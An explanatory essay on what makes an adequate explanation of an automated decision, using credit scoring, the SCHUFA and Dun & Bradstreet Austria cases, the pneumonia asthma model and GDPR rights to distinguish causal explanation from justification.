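# What counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision, and how explainability requirements are checked

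## Automated decisions and the people who ask for explanations

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes largely on the basis of the system's output. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and benefit agencies to check who qualifies for public housing. The person the decision is about, called the affected person, may learn only the result. Explainable AI is research that tries to make these systems' outputs understandable to people. It predates the current wave of machine learning. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining itself. Researchers now have many methods for producing explanations but still don't agree on what makes an explanation good.

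### From a record to a decision

Most of these systems follow the same steps. An organisation takes factors from its record on a person. Factors are the input variables that the system uses, which machine-learning papers call features. A formula or a trained model turns the factors into a score. The organisation compares the score with a cut-off, the value that a case must reach for a favourable decision.

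In 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a credit score that runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. One criterion is payment disruptions, such as defaults and collection proceedings. According to PwC Legal, a person with no disruption on record gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a disruption remains unsettled.

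That last rule is separate from the scoring formula, and such rules are common. Martens and colleagues stress that an AI system is more than its model, since it may combine several models and usually applies business rules and blacklists as well. Someone who has only the scoring formula therefore doesn't have the whole decision procedure.

It helps to be exact about what the score stands for. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set it out for lending. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. Let $x$ be the applicant's true factor values and $p(x)$ the probability that a person with those values repays. The lender would like to approve whenever $p(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the cut-off. But it has only the values in its files, $\tilde{x}$, and a model's estimate,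 $\hat{p}$, so in fact it approves when

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau.$$

The files may be wrong, and so may the estimate. Even if both are right, some people below the cut-off $\tau$ would have repaid. The lender's choice of $\tau$ determines how many such mistakes it accepts, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard that choice as ethical rather than technical.

In a hypothetical example, Ana applies to a lender for a loan. The lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a maximum of 300 points, and passes anyone who scores 200 or more.

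| Factor | Ana's points | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 80 | 120 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 80 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 300 |

Ana has 180 points, so the lender refuses her.

### Where a human may sit in the chain

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who validates every output before anyone acts on it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can stop it. For example, a loan officer who must confirm the decision to refuse Ana a loan is in the loop, while a manager who checks the refusal rate each week and can withdraw the scorecard is on the loop.

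Full automation seems to be rare, at least in British finance. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms in 2024, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Some degree of automated decision-making was much more common, at 55% of uses. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone and staff made the critical or ambiguous ones. The regulators' 2026 survey asked about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, 80% of responding firms had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Those figures are self-reported by about 100 firms. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because the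 2024 figures count uses, the 2026 figures count firms, and agents do much besides make decisions about people.

A refusal is harder to explain when a human is involved in the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that an official can misuse a good prediction or use discretion to make up for a bad one. If Ana's loan officer always follows the score, the scorecard explains why she was refused. If the officer sometimes departs from it, Ana also needs to know why the officer didn't do so for her. Huang and Grote think this problem deserves its own paper and consider only fully automated decisions.

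### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

Anyone who has the lender's points table and Ana's file can redo her score by hand, because the scorecard is a model that people can read directly. Many current models are too complex for this. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a deep neural network passes the factors through many layers of arithmetic, so nobody can usefully follow either from input to output. For such models, engineers run a second algorithm afterwards to work out which factors mattered, and its output is called a post hoc explanation.

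Martens and colleagues see some irony in using a second opaque program to explain the first. The second program can also be wrong about the first. In one of their credit examples, the explanation cites "employment stability" although the model doesn't use it. In another, an analyst uses SHAP, a popular method for dividing a score among the factors. Running it twice on the same case with different random seeds gives two different sets of important factors.

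A readable model avoids this, but it doesn't settle every question people have. SCHUFA calls its new score the world's first completely transparent one for credit checks. Soon after its launch, consumer advice centres were hearing from people who still did not understand their result, and the federation of German consumer organisations collected their accounts in vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" That person can see perfectly well that housing counts. The complaint is that it shouldn't, and no amount of detail about the points will answer it. (These are unusually striking cases that advisers wrote up, and vzbv warns that they give no idea of how frequent such complaints are.)

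*Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found other SCHUFA scores in use alongside the readable one, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. A customer could therefore check every point of the published score and still not know the score a mortgage lender saw.

### One decision or the whole system

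Researchers call the four lines of Ana's result a local explanation because they explain one decision. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. For the scorecard, it would be the full table that converts records into points, together with the cut-off. Anyone with this global explanation and Ana's file could work out the local one. This generally isn't possible with a complex model, because a list of the factors that matter most across all applicants can easily omit the one that led to a particular applicant's rejection, or include several that made no difference to that person.

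Fairness to a group can also differ from fairness to its individual members. Huang and Grote observe that a model may perform about equally well for different demographic groups while one member of a group still has a sound complaint of discrimination. Conversely, a model may harm a group as a whole without harming everyone in it.

### Who asks, and what for

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions of an explanation and merges them into one. It defines an explanation as information that, in a given context and for a given goal, contributes to a target group representative's understanding of a matter. If this definition is right, anyone who calls an explanation adequate has to say for whom and for what purpose. A true statement that meets one reader's needs may be useless to another.

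For a long time, engineers were the main readers of explanations. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that explanations of single decisions went mostly to the people who built the models, for checks before release, and seldom to the people the decisions affected. The finding is old, but it helps explain why some well-known methods suit other readers poorly.

An affected person may want several things, the most basic of which is to understand what happened. Even that is ambiguous, and Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Ana's table answers the first question but not the second, because a factor can help predict repayment without influencing it.

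She may also want to correct a mistake in her file, and for that she has to see what the file contains. The table shows that she has 35 of 40 points for length of residence, but not the date the lender believes she moved in, so she could understand her score completely and never notice that the date was wrong. Seeing the error may not be enough to get it corrected. One man in the consumer federation's collection reported that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he produced a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for, and that it didn't tell him where the data came from.

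Or she may want to do better next time, which the research literature calls recourse. Here a true explanation can fail badly. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the case of a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit. The family also owns a home that it could live in, and under the rules either fact bars admission. A language model explains the refusal by the assets alone. The statement is correct and cites the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it again, this time because of the home. The case is no freak of the rules. Arunkumar went through every combination of circumstances in a simplified version of them and found 2,292 that lead to refusal. In 2,204 of these at least two separate reasons applied, and in none of the 2,204 was it enough to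 fix a single one. (The counts are of possible combinations, and real families will not be spread evenly over them.)

Finally, she may want to contest the decision and have it changed. Freiesleben and colleagues say that a person who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and asks how to change, while a person who contests it holds that it was wrong. Huang and Grote add that the lender has little to lose by helping a customer qualify next year, but may not want her to find its errors. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he had the same experience and were white. Kenji can use the first fact as advice, but he needs the second to contest the decision, even though he can't act on it to qualify. The grounds a decision-maker may not rely on tend to be things people can't easily change, so Huang and Grote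 conclude that a single statement of this kind can't be expected to help a person both improve and contest. Discussing European rights to an explanation, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that even an accurate division of a score among its factors is not meaningful to a person who cannot use it to contest, correct or object.

Front-line users, such as loan officers, caseworkers and doctors, need to know when to disagree with the system. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim as appropriate trust. Explanations that make people more willing to accept a system can work against this. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation matches what the doctor already believes, although the model works differently. Such an explanation helps to get the system adopted but makes it harder for the doctor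 to catch errors.

An appeal body, such as a tribunal, an ombudsman or a lender's own complaints department, needs more information to decide whether a decision should stand than the person needed to complain. Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. They discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. If Behm learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would have good reason to ask for a review. The reviewers would still have to find out whether his disorder caused the low result and whether it has any bearing on the work, and they could not learn either from an explanation of the model's output.

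Auditors and regulators ask whether the system is reliable and fair to different groups across all the people it handles, and whether the organisation had good grounds for using it. Huang and Grote note that a model's reliability is judged by its track record, which takes statistical training to assess and which no applicant could establish from a single case. Detail that suits a specialist is often of little use to the applicant. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected borrower who receives a ranked list of 100 factors, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. A single sentence about income would have helped the borrower far more, though an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about how the lender treats everyone else.

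## Explaining what drove a decision and showing that it was right

The SCHUFA customer who asked what a flat had to do with finances wanted to know why housing should count. A lender can tell such a customer exactly what caused a decision without giving any reason to think it was right. It therefore helps to distinguish an explanation of causes, which identifies the factors that produced an output, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the output was right.

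Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. They build on Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who call explanations descriptive and intrinsic, and justifications normative and extrinsic. One can check an explanation against the system alone, but checking a justification requires an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical norm.

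*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes a similar pair of terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. Getting tested was his motivating reason, but it was a bad reason to donate because his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk.

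Ana's refusal can be taken apart in the same way. With $\tilde{x}$ for the values in her file and $s$ for the scorecard, the whole causal story is

$$s(\tilde{x}) = 80 + 45 + 20 + 35 = 180 < 200.$$

To get from this line to the conclusion that the lender was right to refuse her, someone has to add four premises:

- The file is correct, so that $\tilde{x} = x$, her true values.
- The factors bear on the question, which is whether she will repay.
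- The rule, meaning the points and the cut-off together, is lawful and fair.
- The lender applied the rule to her properly.

None of these follows from the arithmetic.

### What a true list of factors leaves open

Methods that divide a score among the factors take the entries in the file as given. If an entry is wrong, the sum is still correct, but it describes a calculation on bad data. It is easy to forget that these methods assume correct entries if one thinks of justification as something judges do. Babic and colleagues compare justification to the work of an appeal court, and they note that American federal appeal courts usually accept the facts as the trial court found them. That is reasonable after a trial, where both sides have had a chance to dispute the evidence, but usually nobody has tested a lender's file in that way.

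A list of the factors behind a decision does not show that those factors should matter. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, public formula for allocating donor organs that weighs accepted considerations sensibly, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. The rule is easy to understand, but people who understand it will trust it less.

Real cases tend to be less clear, because an odd factor may well predict something. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call a model inscrutable if it is too complex for a person to follow, and nonintuitive if a person can follow it but can't sensibly explain why its patterns hold. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. Using a simpler model would make such a rule easier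 to see, but wouldn't make it easier to evaluate.

Whether the rule is fair may depend on facts about other people. Suppose a hospital in a flu outbreak uses fever and lung capacity to decide which patients are sickest, treats those patients first, and turns away Black patients at four times the rate of White patients. Babic and colleagues point out that this could happen because the White patients really are sicker, or because the measurements miss illness in Black patients more often. The second possibility may well undermine the rule. In either case, a patient who asks which factors counted will be told fever and lung capacity.

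The cut-off behind a decision also needs to be justified. Tajouri and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that the lender refused a loan because their income was below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. That may be true, but it doesn't tell the applicant who set the level or why. In their model of a justification, the lender adds that its policy is meant to protect borrowers from risks they can't bear, that the threshold is based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that people near it can ask for another assessment with updated income data. This is a better explanation, but it mostly asserts that good grounds exist, and a sceptical applicant would still want to see the statistics.

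Finally, someone has to decide whether the rule applies to the case. Tajouri and colleagues imagine two conversations between a lender and a borrower it has refused. In one, the borrower argues that the defaults on record came from a short illness and that every payment since has been on time. The lender concedes that its generalisation may not hold here and offers a review. In the other, the borrower points to a new permanent job, and the lender answers that its 45% limit on debt relative to income applies to everyone. Both lenders had accurately stated why they refused. Whether either was right to refuse depends on how much room its policy leaves for judgement, and a breakdown of the score doesn't show that.

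### Four cases

Suppose all four premises hold for Ana, and the lender writes that she lost 40 points on her payment record, 40 on the length of her credit history and 35 on her debt. She then has a true explanation of a right decision.

Now suppose that the lender's policy sets the cut-off at 200 for large loans and 170 for small ones like hers, and that a clerk applied the wrong one. The lender should have approved her, but her points are the same, and the lender could still send her the same letter.

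Or suppose that the refusal was right, but the letter attributes it to unstable employment, which isn't on the scorecard. Someone who looked only at the outcome would find nothing to correct, but Ana is still worse off. She may look for a steadier job to no effect, and if she disputes the refusal, she will dispute the wrong thing.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a real case of a decision driven by a factor that is indefensible as a reason. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) recounts how the tax authorities used an opaque model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded money back from families it had flagged. A difference in rates doesn't prove that nationality was an input, but the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had used nationality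 as an indicator of risk. Even if nationality had helped to predict fraud, it would have been no reason to suspect a particular family. A truthful list of factors would have shown these families what was wrong with the decision.

### The pneumonia model

A factor can also be unobjectionable and predictive but still be a bad basis for action. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's models consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

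The pattern was real. Hospitals generally sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment helped so much that fewer of them died than of other pneumonia patients. The model had in effect estimated

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}),$$

whereas a hospital deciding whom to send home needs

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

The first probability was low because patients received the care that the hospital would have withdrawn. The records could have been entirely correct, and no law forbids doctors to consider asthma. But asthma didn't bear on the question in the way the hospital needed.

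The project's most accurate model was a neural network. It scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler weighted sum, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers still chose the simple model for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern in the network, but it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would notice. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that added up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors, and it predicted about as well as the less readable methods they tried. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but an expert could find that term and remove it.

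People caught this error because any doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Selbst and Barocas, those who want explanations to judge decisions usually rely on intuition like this, often without saying so. Intuition works well for flagrant errors but helps much less with patterns that are merely strange, and machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody had thought of. Requiring the patterns to be causal wouldn't solve the problem, since the causes of human behaviour can be as surprising as any correlation. For such cases, Selbst and Barocas would have developers document how they built the model, including the alternatives they rejected, so that others can judge how carefully they worked.

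### The case for justification in law

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses credit scoring to argue that the European right to an explanation should include a legal justification. The weights and formulas that engineers work with mean little to a borrower. A lender that passes these on complies with the law on paper but tells the borrower nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

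Górski then draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone actually reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how that person defends it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the ruling follows from them, but isn't expected to report the mental process that produced it. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply report that the expert has settled the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should meet the same standard by giving the borrower the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that leads from these to the refusal.

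Part of the evidence for this view comes from work in which lawyers, some of them in tax law, found technical explanations quite unlike anything they were used to. That supports the claim that the technical output confuses people, but it doesn't show that borrowers would do better with the document Górski proposes. Górski also tends to treat knowledge that a consumer can act on as part of justification, though a lender can provide either without the other. It could tell Ana how to earn another 20 points without giving any reason why 200 should be the pass mark, or defend the pass mark at length without telling her how to reach it.

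Selbst and Barocas are more moderate. They find that the credit and data protection laws they examine deal almost entirely with inscrutability, and that an American lender, for instance, need not say why a factor counted. They regard technical explanations as necessary, because a rule must be described before anyone can evaluate it, but as insufficient for purposes such as preventing discrimination. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly argue, in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, that contesting a decision requires "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency of the system.

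Henin and Le Métayer have tried to build this into a software tool, Algocate. It lets people contest a decision by appealing to norms and, as Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, generates evidence both for and against the decision. An applicant who can see the evidence against a refusal is in a much stronger position to contest it than one who has only the lender's letter.

Courts that review public bodies have long distinguished explaining a decision from showing that it was right. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reports that the EU Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. An authority can therefore be at fault for not giving reasons for a correct decision, and giving full reasons does not make an unlawful decision lawful.

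Researchers disagree about whether a justification has to convince the person who receives it. Henin and Le Métayer hold that it has to connect the decision to a norm. Tajouri and colleagues think that an outside norm isn't strictly required and that the aim is to win the person's reasoned agreement. They apply this to Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Its designers can cite the statute that requires it, but refused applicants mostly don't dispute its legality. These applicants believe that a good student deserves a place on the course he or she chooses. This belief seldom gets a proper answer, because some departments receive between 500 and 1,000 appeals a year and may send standard replies their lawyers prepared in advance. The case is good evidence that citing the law often fails to persuade. However, agreement seems too much to require, because an applicant may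 never accept a refusal that was right.

### The moral case for a right to explanation

Prajescu and Confalonieri call the right to explanation primarily a moral right, because people deserve explanations of choices that significantly affect them and that they don't understand. Kate Vredenburgh gives a fuller argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily leave, such as a benefits agency. People who know how decisions are made there can plan around them and hold officials to account when a decision goes wrong. Opaque systems threaten both abilities. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to an explanation, since it is necessary to protect these abilities and the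 burden of providing one is tolerable. This explanation would include the rules that govern a decision and the reasons for those rules, as well as the causes of the outcome.

Selbst and Barocas also mention that explaining a decision can be a way of respecting the person it affects. They cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people may regard a proceeding as fairer and more tolerable if they are treated properly, even when they lose. But Selbst and Barocas doubt that respect alone can guide policy, because it doesn't determine what kind of explanation to give or how much accuracy to sacrifice for it.

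Babic and colleagues agree that people are owed something, but think it is a justification. Having to justify a decision restrains power, because the decision-maker must commit to a statement that others can challenge, and it gives everyone an occasion to reconsider the rule. Babic and colleagues wouldn't require a justification for every output. Automated financial trades need none, while a patient denied a scarce organ has a strong claim to one. For decisions in between, a person might have to apply for one. Vredenburgh's demand is safer for someone in Ana's position. If the lender cites her payment record to justify the refusal, she needs a causal account to find out whether that record affected the decision.

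### Whether machines face a double standard

Human officials can't explain their decisions in the technical sense either. Nobody can list the events in a loan officer's brain that led to a refusal, and the officer may be wrong about their own motives. The officer may favour a well-groomed applicant over a dishevelled one without noticing. Judges sometimes decide which outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it.

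Some philosophers conclude that critics hold machines to a double standard. They would require roughly the same explanation of a machine's decision that people ask of each other, a short statement of the main considerations and how much weight each one had. They worry that stricter demands could keep good systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them. They think the transparency required should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. But they accept that regulators might set a higher standard for machines that could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

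This is a good argument against demanding an account of every system's inner workings, but a much weaker one against demanding justification, which officials already have to give. A caseworker who refuses a benefit should be able to show that the facts were right and that the rules led to a refusal, whatever went on in the caseworker's head. Górski and Babic and colleagues use the same comparison with judges to argue for justification.

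Machines are also easier to examine than people. A lender can run Ana's file again with one entry changed to see whether the result changes, but it can't recreate a loan officer's state of mind on a particular morning. If people can easily find out more about a machine, it doesn't seem unfair to ask for more. Critics sometimes add that one model may decide millions of cases. Defenders of the double-standard argument answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country. That is true, but supreme courts generally publish long opinions and invite lawyers to criticize them.

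### Whether accuracy matters more than reasons

Perhaps people should care mainly about whether decisions are correct. Babic and colleagues observe that doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. People trust a drug because of the trials and the institutions behind it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also warn that insisting on models people can read can mean accepting less accurate ones, in medicine and elsewhere. The pneumonia researchers accepted a less accurate model when they gave up the neural network.

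Accuracy supports the premise that a rule is sound, but how it is measured matters. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and observe the result. The pneumonia models' accuracy figures, by contrast, came from the records of patients who had received the usual care. The asthma rule fitted those records, so removing it would, if anything, have made the model look slightly less accurate. No amount of testing on such data would have exposed the danger. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions might have exposed it, but would have put patients at risk.

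High average accuracy also doesn't show that a particular decision was right. If a scorecard is right nine times out of ten, Ana still doesn't know whether it was wrong about her. Babic and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable.

### Justifications for almost any outcome

The most serious problem with justifications is that they are easy to make up. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose system rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Some employers might sincerely hold these respectable aims, but this company may be using them to hide a wish to exclude poorer applicants or ethnic minorities.

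People don't always examine the reasons they are given. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person had five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost as many as for a real reason. When the person had twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason. People may therefore be more careful when more is at stake, but findings from a photocopier queue may not apply to decisions such as loan applications.

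Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can give false justifications and rely on public scrutiny to expose them. Their comparison with appeal courts makes false justifications harder to expose than necessary. They say an appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion even if something else may have motivated the ruling, except in extreme cases such as a bribe. American courts are stricter with government agencies. As Brandes recounts, they judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court restated in 2020, an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. This prevents an agency from inventing a better case once somebody sues, though it doesn't reveal anyone's private motives.

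Software will make it easier to invent a justification. Górski expects that language models could write justifications for credit decisions, and suggests adding a layer of logical rules because such models sometimes present false information as fact. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and set the goal that the algorithm itself should help people understand why its decision is correct. Babic and colleagues would leave the task to people because, they argue, no collection of facts can determine which values should prevail. But a person can write a false justification too. A lender might defend its decision to refuse Ana with an excellent argument about prudent lending and late payments. If its system had really rejected her for her postcode, that argument would be irrelevant, and she could discover this only from a true account of the factors the system used.

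## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Ana's right to a true account of the factors depends on where she lives. In the European Union, she could ask how the lender's system used her data. In the United States, the lender would have to give her its main reasons but would not have to say what was wrong with her record. Neither jurisdiction generally requires a private lender to show her that the refusal was right.

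### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person contest the decision, give their point of view, and have a human intervene.

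Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". Recital 71 mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision, but recitals are part of the preamble and aren't binding by themselves. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

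Courts also had to decide who owed the information when one company calculated a score and another used it. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

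The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the credit bureau would have owed no information because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender usually couldn't have explained the score because it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

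Article 22 therefore covers many cases where an employee formally signs the refusal, but not all of them. It probably doesn't apply if a loan officer weighs the score together with a good deal of other evidence. Article 15(1)(h) requires information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty but doesn't clearly impose one.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice gave the fullest account of what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically and found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a protected trade secret meant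 it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

The agency had given CK a score and told her only that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that nobody could understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. An equivalent letter to Ana would be false, because her payment record can earn up to 120 points and her length of residence only 40, but she couldn't work that out from her total.

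The information the agency gave CK also seemed to contradict what had happened to her. The score it gave her indicated that she was a very good risk, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because of the agency's assessment. The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard the next stage of the case, saw clear signs that the information was untrue.

CK needed that next stage because winning in 2019 had got her nothing. The agency provided no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to act because it thought the agency had already said enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court now had to specify what the agency must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed this as the minimum:

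- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For Ana, that would mean the dates and amounts in her file, her scores of 80, 45, 20 and 35 points, and the rule that the lender adds these four numbers and requires a total of 200. It would also mean the ranges behind the scores, for instance that any residence of six to nine years earns 35 points.

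The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the information was accurate. The agency should therefore give her a list of scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

It is easy to see why one person's score isn't enough for this. Suppose Ana's lender sends her a false points table $s'$. If $\tilde{x}$ is her file, the table only has to satisfy

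$$s'(\tilde{x}) = 180.$$

An applicant can't verify a lender's table of points just by adding them up, because many false tables give the same total. The lender could report 60 points for payment record, 50 for debt, 30 for credit history and 40 for residence, and the sum would match her score even if the lender had used different points. A false table is much harder to construct if she can also see the files and scores of many other applicants, because it must give the correct total for each of them too. This check would reveal information about those applicants, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice about their privacy as well as the agency's trade secrets.

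### What the Court required

The Court of Justice reasoned that the information is meant to let people use their rights to comment on a decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The ruling largely ended the old argument about the recital.

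The organisation must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The organisation must meet these requirements even if the system is complicated.

The Court held that sending only a complex formula isn't enough to comply, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people would understand neither. This partly conflicts with the expert's list, but the Court didn't say that the expert was wrong to ask for CK's value on each factor, and it didn't rule out that an organisation may sometimes have to disclose a formula.

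The Court then suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept an explanation telling CK how far different data would have led to a different result. Ana's lender might write a short note saying that it used four factors, and that a full 120 points for payment record would have raised her total to 220 and got her the loan. However, the Court said only that the national court "could" find this sufficient for this kind of scoring, so lenders would be unwise to treat it as a safe formula for every system.

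The judgment also separates the right to a copy of one's data, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), from the right to an explanation under point (h). Ana would want both, and she needs the copy to check whether the lender has the right date for her move. CK could use the same right of access to obtain the credit profile that the agency had actually supplied to the phone operator. Under point (h), the agency would have to explain how it arrived at that profile and why it differed from the flattering one it had sent her.

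These requirements concern what caused the decision. The agency must report what it did with CK's data, but it doesn't have to argue in that report that address or sex is a sound basis for judging whether someone will pay a phone bill. The right of access is meant to help people find out whether an organisation has processed their data lawfully, so a good explanation may well lead to a dispute about justification, but it doesn't have to include a justification. Górski's proposal for a full legal justification therefore still goes further than the Court does.

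The Court was less helpful on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine that it is accurate. The Court repeated that the explanation must cover what the organisation actually applied, but it didn't give CK the comparison scores or any other way to check the explanation herself. This is a weakness because the first explanation in the case was probably untrue.

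### Trade secrets and shared statistics

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. Under the judgment, an organisation that makes this objection must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state can't decide the result in advance.

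This arrangement gives CK some indirect protection against a false explanation, since an official who sees the secret formula can check the agency's explanation against it. But it works best against a company that openly refuses to answer. A company that sends a plausible false letter and never mentions secrecy may go unnoticed unless someone has reason to complain.

A later Austrian case concerned data that aren't about any one person. PPC Land (2026) reports that a man asked a credit bureau in 2021 what data it held on him. He later argued that the statistical values behind his score were his personal data, because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025 and ordered the bureau to disclose them within four weeks.

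On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It accepted that a score assigned to a person is personal data, even if the score is wrong. But general economic statistics may be the same for many people, and using one to calculate a person's score does not make it a fact about that person.

The court expressly left open whether the bureau had to disclose the statistics under Article 15(1)(h), which was at issue in separate proceedings. Suppose Ana's lender based her residence points partly on how often people in her district default. She could get her address history and correct it, but after this ruling she could not demand the district's default rate as her own data. She could still argue that an explanation without the rate doesn't describe the procedure the lender actually applied. That argument looks strong if the rate made a difference to the result,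 although the lender might be able to answer it by describing the statistic without giving the number.

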